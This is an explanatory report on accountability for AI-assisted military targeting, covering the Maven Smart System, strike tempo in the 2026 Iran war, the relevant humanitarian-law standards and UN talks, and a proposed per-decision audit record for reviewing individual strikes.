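# Accountability for individual AI targeting decisions made at machine speed

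## AI-assisted targeting and the gap between strike speed and review speed

Targeting is the work of choosing what an armed force will attack, matching a weapon to it and checking the result. It used to be slow because people had to gather photographs, reports and intercepted signals by hand before they could judge whether a building or vehicle was a proper target. Several armed forces now give much of that work to AI. Software searches imagery for possible targets, combines what is known about them and suggests which aircraft or missile to send, so commanders can approve far more attacks in a day. Each attack still involves an individual decision, which includes the choice to strike one target at one time and the machine outputs and human approvals that led to it. Holding anyone accountable for that decision requires someone to review it afterwards, and reviews have not sped up nearly as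 much as approvals.

Such an examination tests compliance with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) names three of its principles that may become harder to observe as decisions speed up. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians, such as doing everything feasible to verify a target and calling off the attack if the target proves unlawful.

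### The targeting cycle and what AI does in it

US forces follow a six-phase cycle set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). A commander issues objectives and priorities. Staff develop individual targets, then compare the weapons and other means available for each. The commander decides and assigns forces, and units plan and carry out the mission. The last phase is combat assessment, which includes battle damage assessment, the staged study of what a strike hit and what effect it had. Military lawyers advise throughout, but the commander who validates a target is ultimately legally responsible for it, according to *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes* by the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog.

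The same manual separates deliberate targeting, for targets that planners know about and schedule in advance, from dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up during current operations. A planned target may have had a file for months before the attack, while the same reasoning about a dynamic target has to be completed before the opportunity passes. POGO notes that the doctrine calls for the same general rigour in the intelligence behind both.

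The main US software for AI-assisted targeting is the Maven Smart System, a map-based interface that US commands and NATO allies now use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the fullest public description. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it and became the system's main builder. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

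Maven starts with sensor data. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications among the sources used in Iran. Software now does most of the work of assembling the data. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analysing it.

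Computer-vision models then search the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and human analysts check the labels. Large language models let analysts query the data in plain English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. A user can turn a box into a target nomination, a proposal to attack something or someone. Maven then ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this sequence used to run across eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

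CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the best-regarded targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 staff instead of more than 2,000. Exercises lack many of the ambiguities of a real city. A hundredfold cut in staff also means that far fewer people handled any one target and could later explain it.

CSIS reports little about the last stage, assessment after the strike, except that users can watch the effects on surveillance feeds. In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, says one reason for the imbalance is that militaries rarely ask for, and so do not get, civilian-harm features in their AI tools. He sees the biggest risk in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a person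 or a machine decides.

Diagrams of the targeting cycle show a person at every important step, but not how much that person can do there. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, uses an invented case to show how a person can be present at each step and still add almost nothing to the machine's output. Software flags trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text, which a program translates as containing the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is away. A second program matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, just enough to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review social media posts, contacts and location data, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. Command signs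 off quickly and sends a drone to watch the site. The case is an advocacy group's illustration and cannot show how long any real analyst took, though Airwars states that advanced militaries already use the technologies in it, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it.

### Two kinds of system and two levels of review

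Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for a person to approve or reject. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Public debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, which are only one category of military AI that can affect civilians, according to Just Security. When a decision-support system proposes a strike, a person approves that particular target, and an investigator can later ask what the approver saw and how long they looked. When an autonomous weapon carries out a strike, the last human decision to examine is the one to activate it in a certain place for a certain time, which may have come before whatever it hit was in view.

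Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported. That may settle little, according to Just Security, if operators approve only the finished recommendation and never look at the data and assumptions behind it.

Review also happens at two levels. Policy-level review examines the rules, weapon or software that authorise a whole class of strikes, while decision-level review examines a single decision on its own facts. Early tests of Maven show why policy-level review cannot replace decision-level review. The software identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security. Those numbers could help a policy-level reviewer decide whether to field the software, restrict it to clear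 weather or require a human check, but they don't show which objects the software wrongly marked as tanks on a given morning, or whether the analyst who approved one of them had reason to notice the error. Even if the software were far more accurate, the same question would remain about each mistake it still made.

### The tempo of the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury. Almost all the figures for its tempo, the number of targets approved or struck in a given time, come from the two militaries, and they do not all measure the same thing. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) warns that targets, strikes and munitions are separate counts, because one strike may release several bombs and several strikes may hit one target.

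General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the best-known figure, more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, at a briefing on 2 March. The Department of War published the transcript as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Caine was describing the American operation and mentioned Israel's sorties separately, so the figure is best read as a count of US targets. It was also a peak, because *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (Phillips, 2026) reports a CENTCOM total of just over 1,700 after 72 hours, which leaves roughly 700 for the second and third days together.

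The figure for the first 96 hours comes from a sworn statement that Stanley gave in June, in a lawsuit over a Mississippi power plant that supplies data centres of Elon Musk's company xAI. He stated that US forces had sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in that time, a passage that C4ISRNET (2026) brought to wider notice. The force therefore struck a new target every 2.9 minutes on average, day and night. This average across the entire campaign does not measure how long anyone spent on a single target, since many teams worked in parallel and planners had prepared much of the list beforehand. Stanley's munitions count is also hard to reconcile with the account of Caine, who had spoken of tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance after only two days.

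CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the American total at more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, the 38th day. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israel carried out about 10,800 attacks in 38 days on around 4,000 targets, which were made up of some 6,700 components. Adding the two target counts gives the often-used figure of about 17,000 in 40 days. The sum mixes units, because Israel might count a whole base with several buildings as one target, and the newspaper cautions that the two countries' targets are not entirely comparable.

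On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States and Israel had together hit more than 15,000 targets, according to AFP's *US, Israel hit more than 15,000 targets in Iran war* (2026). Cooper had announced 5,500 American targets two days earlier, so Israel would have had to strike more than 9,000 in two weeks, over twice its final count for the entire period. Hegseth may have been adding Israeli attacks to American targets. Either way, 17,000 is usable as an order of magnitude but not as a precise count of individual decisions.

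Even with these reservations, the campaign in Iran was exceptionally fast. Airwars calculates that Israel struck an average of about 478 targets a day in the first 23 days of its bombing of Gaza in 2023, and that the US-led coalition against Islamic State took six months to strike about 3,000. Israel did claim to have struck 1,600 targets in Lebanon on one day in September 2024, more than the United States struck on the first day in Iran, but the daily number fell to 280 within the week.

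### How much of the speed comes from AI

Nobody outside the two governments can say how much of the increase in strikes came from the software. CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but comparing totals cannot separate the software's effect from that of the number of aircraft and missiles or the length of the preparation. Caine credited months, and in some cases years, of planning against this particular set of targets. Stanley credited Maven with enabling the 2,000 strikes, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, but that is about the number the military had announced for all its strikes over those four days, so his statement does not isolate the software's share either. He also praised the contribution of Grok, xAI's language model, without explaining how operators used it. Press reports from the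 same days described a different model, Anthropic's Claude, as part of the targeting process. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

The later course of the campaign suggests that software did not remove every bottleneck. After three weeks, the American pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest, but it is also likely, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, that the original target list was running out and that new targets took time to identify and validate. The speed of the strikes also does not show how good the targeting was. Advocates of Maven argue that it makes targeting more accurate and less harmful, but *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for either claim.

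Human reviewers were probably under the most pressure when judging targets that were not on the prepared list. *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (Lopez, 2026) reports that 4,000 of U.S. forces' 13,000 targets were dynamic, meaning they appeared when aircraft were already in the air. No public record shows how long reviewers spent on each. Cooper has said that AI cuts processes that took hours or days to seconds, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the window for checking a target package was "exceedingly small".

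The work that follows a strike has not sped up comparably. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that it may take days, weeks or months to learn whether an attack had its intended military effect. Finding out whom it killed and why someone approved it requires further inquiry. Approving a target can take minutes, while investigating a single strike takes weeks or months. Almost nine months after the bombing of a school in Minab on the first day of the war, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

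## What the law requires states to review, and the standard for judging a single attack

International humanitarian law requires checks long before an attack and again afterward, but only some of them concern an individual decision. Most of these checks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the Protocol, so any duty they have must come from customary law (practices that states generally follow and accept as law) or from their own military regulations.

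### From weapons review to investigation

The earliest check is the weapons review in Article 36. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers review the system itself, such as a missile or an image-recognition model, and consider how it normally performs and when its use would be unlawful, without knowing its specific future targets. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reminded diplomats in March that Article 36 already makes these reviews a legal obligation. States outside the Protocol have more freedom. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors this body of law, listed no general duty to review weapons in its 2005 study of customary law, and the United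 States conducts its reviews under Pentagon policy that dates from 1974.

Article 36 is hard to apply to decision-support software. A state can argue that such software is not a weapon because it fires nothing. The counterargument is that software that changes how a force finds its targets is still a new means or method of warfare. Updates also complicate the review, because a model that developers retrain afterward may no longer behave like the one the lawyers examined.

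Once a system is in use, Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to commanders at the appropriate level. The ICRC regards this as customary law, and Pentagon Directive 2311.01, which sets up the US law-of-war programme, requires advisers in any case. Article 82 does not require a lawyer to approve each strike. At the pace of the first days in Iran, a command that wanted legal advice on every target would have needed many lawyers working in parallel, which the Article did not oblige it to supply.

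Article 57 sets the standard for a single attack. It requires the people who plan or decide on the attack to verify the target, judge whether the attack is proportionate, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. The United States accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions, so the core of Article 57 binds it too. However, the United States does not accept as custom the Article's rule on choosing between targets of similar military value.

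The last duty, to investigate, has the most scattered legal basis. The Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined, oblige states to search for and try people suspected of "grave breaches", but the 1949 list of these crimes was written mainly to protect people in enemy hands. Protocol I extended it to certain unlawful attacks. When a state outside the Protocol carries out a bombing, the duty to investigate rests on customary law and national rules. The ICRC takes customary law to require states to investigate every alleged war crime by their own forces. Among national rules, Directive 2311.01, for example, requires US units to report incidents when credible information points to a possible violation.

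*Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2019), which Noam Lubell, Jelena Pejic and Claire Simmons wrote for the Geneva Academy, a Swiss research institute, and the ICRC, gives the fullest account of what such an investigation involves. The guidelines are not binding, though they draw on binding law and on the practice of several armed forces. They begin with an assessment of the incident, because the law tolerates some incidental harm and civilian deaths alone do not prove a violation. A suspected war crime then calls for a criminal investigation, while an administrative inquiry may be enough for other possible violations. In either case, an effective investigation should be able to establish whether a violation occurred and which individual and systemic factors contributed to it. Because systemic factors are included, an inquiry into a single AI-assisted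 strike can trace the cause to a faulty model or an outdated database, even if nobody who carried out the strike did anything wrong.

### The reasonable commander

Under the law, the decision to approve a strike is judged by what the decision-maker knew or should have known beforehand, rather than by what investigators learn later, such as who was in the building.

The usual starting point is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in late 1944. Rendulic expected Soviet troops to pursue him, so he ordered the population evacuated and housing destroyed across Finnmark. The pursuit never came in the strength he feared, and the destruction proved unnecessary. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge. The judges held that they had to assess the situation as it appeared to him at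 the time, and that a mistaken judgement was not criminal if he had weighed the facts and could honestly conclude that military necessity required the destruction.

The Rendulic rule is generous to commanders because it depends largely on what they honestly believed. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a more demanding test when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, a commander who ignores an available report is not excused by sincerely believing the attack was proportionate.

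Under this test, an attack that kills a family by mistake may be lawful, and an attack that happens to hit a real command post may be unlawful if nobody took feasible steps to verify the target. A bad outcome is a reason to open a review, but it cannot settle whether the attack was lawful. To establish criminal liability, a prosecutor must prove intent or another guilty state of mind as well as an unreasonable decision.

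### When software chose the information

Both judgments treat the information available to the commander as fixed. With a decision-support system, the software has already selected much of that information and left most of the data off the screen. If the approver sees a yellow box, a label and a confidence score, it is unclear whether "the information available" means those three items, everything stored in the system, or everything someone could have found out with a phone call.

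The narrowest reading, which counts only what the commander was shown, would make nearly every approval reasonable. A commander who sees only a high score and a recommendation has little reason to refuse, and the less the software displays, the safer the commander is legally. That is hard to reconcile with Article 57, which requires everything feasible to be done to verify a target. The widest reading, which counts all the data behind a nomination, is unfair to the commander because no one can read it all in a few minutes. The most defensible reading counts what was on the screen and whatever a careful person in that post would have opened or requested in the time actually available.

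An accident that predates AI targeting shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility when some people supply information and others act on it. In May 1999, American aircraft in NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency. US intelligence staff had used an unsuitable method to locate the agency from its street address, and the databases that should have flagged the embassy did not have its correct location. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor reported in 2000 that the aircrew bore no responsibility for having the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because another agency had given them wrong information.

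The same committee also stated that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. Together, the two findings give a fair approach to AI. An approver may rely on a system, as commanders have always relied on staff, but the reliance has to be reasonable. An officer who knew how badly early versions of Maven recognised tanks in snow, and still approved a snowy image based on its label, would struggle to show that the reliance was reasonable. If nobody had told the officer, whoever fielded the software without a warning would be at fault. A reviewer therefore needs the test results from the weapons review even when examining a single strike.

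States commonly define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The law therefore allows for limited checking when a missile launcher is about to fire. But commanders sometimes create the time pressure themselves, for example by aiming to strike a thousand targets in a day. That aim is a weak reason for not rechecking a building that has been on a target list for months, and a reviewer should ask why the attack could not wait an hour.

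### Inferring a decision from its effects

Courts often have no record of what a commander knew, so they infer it from the damage. The best-known attempt was in the case against Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose forces shelled Knin and three other towns in August 1995 during Operation Storm, the campaign to retake the Serb-held Krajina region. Gotovina had ordered his artillery to put the towns under fire. The prosecution argued that this meant the towns as a whole, while the defence argued that it meant military objectives within them.

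The Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges tried to determine whether the shelling was lawful by comparing where shells had landed with the locations of military objectives in each town. Because artillery is inaccurate, they treated impacts within 200 metres of an objective as consistent with lawful fire, and impacts further away as evidence that the gunners had aimed at civilian areas. Most of the shells had landed within 200 metres, but the judges found that too many had landed further away for error to explain. They relied heavily on this analysis, along with the wording of the order, when they found the attacks unlawful in 2011 and sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

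The appeals judges overturned the convictions in November 2012. All five agreed that the trial judges had erred in setting the 200-metre margin, because no evidence supported it. Witnesses had explained that accuracy depends on factors such as the gun, range, wind and air temperature, yet the trial judges had applied the same margin to every town. A three-judge majority also accepted that some shells that landed far from fixed objectives might have been aimed at moving targets, such as military vehicles. The majority considered the remaining evidence too weak to support the convictions without the margin, but the two dissenting judges thought the majority had dismissed that evidence too readily.

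In the same trial, the judges tried to assess one decision on its own facts. Gotovina's gunners had fired twelve shells at the apartment of Milan Martić, the Krajina Serb leader, in a residential part of Knin. The trial judges accepted that Martić was a lawful target but found the risk to civilians excessive. On appeal, the majority objected that the trial judges had never concretely assessed the military advantage of hitting him.

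The Gotovina case still allows inferences about an attack from its effects, provided that someone can establish the weapon's margin of error and the position of every plausible target at the moment of firing. Guided weapons make the margin of error easier to establish. If a bomb lands within a few metres of its aim point, there is little doubt about which building the crew meant to hit, but the impact reveals almost nothing about why they chose it. If a machine nominated the target, any error is likely to lie in the identification of the building rather than the flight of the bomb, and investigators cannot tell from a crater what the analyst saw on screen.

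### Approving a system or judging each attack

Governments and lawyers disagree about how much of the required judgement a commander can exercise in advance. On one view, responsibility is settled when a commander authorises a tested system within defined limits. Armed forces have long used weapons whose operators never see the target. A passing ship sets off a naval mine, and a warship's close-in gun engages incoming missiles too quickly for a sailor to approve each burst. In these cases the commander exercises judgement in deciding where to use the weapon, for how long and against what.

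Supporters of this view can also point out that thousands of trials measure a system's error rate under known conditions, and that a tired analyst with three minutes to decide may do worse than the machine. Responsibility might even become clearer, because one named officer would answer for the activation and its limits, whereas in a chain of hurried approvals each person can blame the one before. The United States made a version of this argument in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. According to the paper, the priority is that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, which does not always require manual control.

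The opposing case begins with the wording of Article 57, which places its duties on people who plan or decide on "an attack". Whether verification was feasible depends on the circumstances at the time. Proportionality depends on the advantage expected from hitting this target now, and destroying a bridge may bring no advantage once the enemy has crossed it. Testing a weapon in advance cannot establish these facts, and a 95% accuracy rate does not show whether the system is right about the target in front of the commander. Circumstances may also change between activation and the strike, for example if soldiers surrender or a bus stops beside the target. The ICRC has argued since 2021 for limits on the duration, area and scale of use of autonomous weapons, partly so that a person can exercise judgement over a specific attack.

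For decision-support systems, the second position is much stronger, because a person decides on each attack and Article 57 applies to that person. Earlier approval of the software may make it reasonable to give weight to its output, but it cannot replace the required verification. The question is harder for autonomous weapons. An anti-missile gun on a ship in open water can run for hours without the relevant facts changing, so advance judgement works well. It is much less convincing for a drone that hunts vehicles over a town for an afternoon. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how tight the limits are, and whether the facts the commander relied on at activation were still likely to be true when the weapon struck.

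### What counts as one attack

The claim that each attack needs its own judgement leaves open what counts as one attack. Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, but gives no rule for counting them. This hardly matters for a single bomb, but if an officer activates a group of drones that destroy ten vehicles over six hours, that could count as one attack or as several, each needing its own judgement.

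Suppose nine of the vehicles are on an empty road and the tenth is parked beside a clinic. If the whole operation is one attack, a reviewer compares the total expected harm with the total military advantage, and the advantage of destroying the nine vehicles on the road may outweigh the harm at the clinic. If each strike is a separate attack, the value of the tenth vehicle alone must justify the strike beside the clinic, and it may not. But no person decided on that strike individually, so the reviewer can judge only the decision of the officer who activated the drones before the vehicle had parked there.

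Existing law gives some support to each way of counting. When the United Kingdom and several other states ratified the Protocol, they declared that they would assess the military advantage from an attack as a whole, not from its isolated parts. Article 51 of the Protocol limits this by forbidding bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. An activation order that covered everything in a town that resembled a military vehicle would come close to violating that prohibition.

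Diplomats at the UN have proposed limits on what a weapon can do once activated, but have left the word "attack" undefined. The proposals appear in a December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Rolling text* (2025) proposed that states restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements" that a weapon can undertake autonomously. It also called for a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly with regard to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. These limits would help a reviewer check whether the officer had reason to expect lawful results from the few strikes the weapon could carry out. They would not settle whether to weigh the harm from each strike separately or from all the strikes together.

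### What US policy requires

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term, so the level can differ between weapons and situations. The rule does not require a person to approve each target. Many autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. The weapons must keep their engagements within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions, and must stop or seek further instructions if they cannot.

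Most of the review the directive requires is at the policy level. One clause covers individual decisions by requiring people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive does not explain how a reviewer would later find out whether they did. Because it deals with weapons, it largely excludes decision-support software such as Maven.

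The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, come closer to addressing individual targeting decisions. One of them, "traceable", calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and its development, with auditable methods and data sources and documented design. A tool could meet that standard without keeping any record of a particular target nomination. An investigator could then trace how engineers built the system, but not necessarily why someone approved a given target.

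The directive is under revision. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It does not list traceability, although "controllable" includes the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's national security AI memo gets right and leaves unresolved* interprets the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with an external regulator. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the requirement for human judgement had long caused friction between fast procurement and legal review, and the update might relax that requirement for some lower-risk systems. The 90 days ended on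 3 September. Tan (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the government had still not published a new version by late September.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The expert group in Geneva also dropped traceability. A United Nations transcript records that, during the drafting, Mexico welcomed references to predictability, explainability and traceability as a foundation for human control and accountability. The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026 without those references. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes the weaker text to pressure from states including Russia and the United States, and notes that it also lost its references to reliability, ethical considerations, and design and development. The Pentagon itself had adopted traceability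 as a principle six years earlier.

Negotiators also removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which drew on Washington Post reporting. This deletion bears even more directly on individual decisions. Tan, relying on the same newspaper, adds that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting on the last day, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

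The report does keep a requirement for "control and human judgment". Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred an earlier wording but accepted this one because it read the text as making clear that humans exercise the control. The amount of control required remains open. At a preparatory meeting a week after the report's adoption, Russia agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its form and methods, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On that reading, one state could require a person to assess every target, another could treat the activation order as enough, and both would comply. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the agreed elements as the basis for a treaty.

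The review conference in November did not authorise treaty negotiations. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, while Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold's critical account of the last night, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), describes how the proposed mandate was weakened. At 2 a.m. the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the proposal no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

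The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Even a binding treaty might leave out much of the targeting seen in Iran, because the December 2025 draft covered only autonomous weapons. A strike that software proposes and an officer approves in a few seconds falls outside that scope, and Article 57 and the reasonable commander test would still govern it.

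## What must be recorded for each decision

A reviewer can apply the reasonable commander test only if the armed force kept the information the commander had. Memory is a poor substitute, especially when an officer approved dozens of strikes in one shift. The force therefore needs a decision record, which is stored data from which a reviewer can reconstruct an individual decision.

A decision can be recorded completely without anyone understanding how the model works internally. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability, whether a system can be independently assessed, from explainability, which concerns making its processes understandable to people. An investigator who never learns why a neural network gave a building a high score can still establish which image it received, what score it returned and who relied on that score.

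### The fields of the record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which model version was live, which settings applied and who approved the release, and it may have to search through tracking tools, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes a single time-stamped trail that links technical changes with approvals and waivers. A targeting record needs those links too, along with data on what the approver saw and did for each decision.

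| Field | What to store | Question it later helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The images, reports and database entries as they stood, with the age of each | What could the approver have known? |
| Version | Exact identifiers for the software and the model | Did tests of this version reveal a weakness, and can investigators run it again? |
| Settings | The score needed for a nomination, any filters, and who last changed them | Did a change of settings put this target on the list? |
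| Output | The label, confidence score and any explanation on display | What did the machine propose, and how sure did it appear? |
| Alternatives | Other targets, weapons and times that staff considered, with the reasons for rejecting them | Was there a feasible way to cause less harm? |
| Warnings | Each alert, how long it stayed on screen and who dismissed it | Did the approver have a reason to doubt the output? |
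| Review | Pages opened, time on each, searches and calls | Did anyone verify the target? |
| Approval | Each approver's identity, role and authority | Who made the decision? |
| Legal advice | The lawyer's question, the facts supplied and the answer | Did the lawyer know about the weak point? |
| Times | Every event, on synchronised clocks | What did people know before the strike, and what only afterwards? |

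The inputs are the easiest field to get wrong. The record has to hold a copy of each input as it was at the moment of the decision, because an investigator who follows a link to a database entry six months later may find that someone has corrected it. The record also needs the date of each observation and the date its file was last changed, because a file that a clerk reformatted last week may contain a decade-old observation that nobody has checked since.

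The settings matter because a person chooses the score a target must reach to be nominated. If a commander lowers the required score from 0.90 to 0.80, the software will nominate more targets without any change in the model or the evidence. A reviewer who sees only a target's score cannot tell whether it would have been nominated under the earlier setting. A score of 0.87 means an 87 percent chance of being right only if tests have shown that about 87 of every 100 nominations with that score were correct. The record should therefore cite the test results for the version of the model that produced the score.

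The systems that log a decision need synchronised clocks, because a timing error can change what an officer appears to have known. Suppose a drone's clock runs 40 seconds behind the approver's console, and a child walks into view 20 seconds after the approval. The logs would place the child in view 20 seconds before the approval, and the officer would appear to have ignored the child. If the drone's clock ran ahead instead, the logs could excuse an officer who did know the child was there.

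The software cannot capture every step behind a decision. An approver may have studied the same building on paper the week before, or settled a doubt by shouting across the room. The record needs a place to note such steps at the time, because an officer who first mentions them after a bad strike will be hard to believe. It also needs to include the question the lawyer considered. An entry that reads "Legal approved" is nearly useless without it, because a lawyer who considers whether a bomb is too large for a depot may have accepted that the building is a depot.

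For an autonomous weapon, most of these fields describe the activation. The record should include which types of target the officer allowed, the area and time limits, and what the officer knew about civilians there. The weapon's log has to include what the weapon detected and why each detection matched the permitted types. Without that log, a reviewer can judge the activation but cannot tell whether the weapon stayed within the limits the officer set.

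### An invented example

In this invented case, software nominates a warehouse on the edge of a town as a military store, with a score of 0.87 against a threshold of 0.80. The model relied on a satellite image from that morning showing six trucks at the loading dock, a military radio signal from the area two days earlier, and a database entry that labels the building "military storage". An analyst wrote the label nine years ago and nobody has confirmed it since.

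The nomination reaches a reviewer at 10:10. The reviewer sees an alert that one source is more than five years old and dismisses it after two seconds. The reviewer then looks at the satellite image for 50 seconds and passes the nomination on without opening the database entry. A legal adviser says yes when asked whether a 500-pound bomb would be proportionate against an unoccupied military store. The commander approves the strike at 10:14. At 10:41 the bomb hits the warehouse, which belongs to a food distributor, and kills four workers.

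A minimal record would read "military storage, 0.87, approved 10:14". An investigator would see a score comfortably above the threshold and an approval from the right person, and might well conclude that the mistake was reasonable. The full record shows that the reviewer had a specific reason to doubt the label but did not follow it up, and that the lawyer assumed the label was correct when answering. It also shows that 27 minutes passed between approval and impact, which was probably enough time to ask for a fresh check.

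The investigator now knows whom to interview and what to ask, but none of this proves that anyone broke the law. The radio signal may have been strong evidence on its own, or the reviewer may have checked the warehouse the day before and failed to note it. Because the record holds the inputs and the model version, the investigator can also use replay, running the stored inputs through the stored software again without the old label, to learn whether the score would have fallen below 0.80.

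### Storage for a day of 1,000 decisions

A rough estimate suggests that storing such a detailed record would cost little. Suppose each record contains 20 still images of 10 megabytes each (200 megabytes), ten minutes of drone video at 5 megabits a second (375 megabytes), ten minutes of the reviewer's screen at 2 megabits a second (150 megabytes), and 5 megabytes of text, settings and clicks. Each record would then take up 730 megabytes. A day of 1,000 records would need 730 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop's drive. Records for the roughly 13,000 targets that CENTCOM counted in Iran would need about 9.5 terabytes.

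The estimate depends mostly on video. Keeping an hour of footage from each of four cameras, instead of ten minutes from one, raises the daily total to about 9.4 terabytes. The force should also record rejected nominations, because an approval means little if the reviewer approves everything. If the software nominated ten targets for every one that people approved, keeping a 730-megabyte record of every nomination would take 7.3 terabytes a day. Storing the models adds little, since the force needs only one copy of each version and can refer to it by its identifier. Even the larger totals are modest for an organisation that already stores drone footage.

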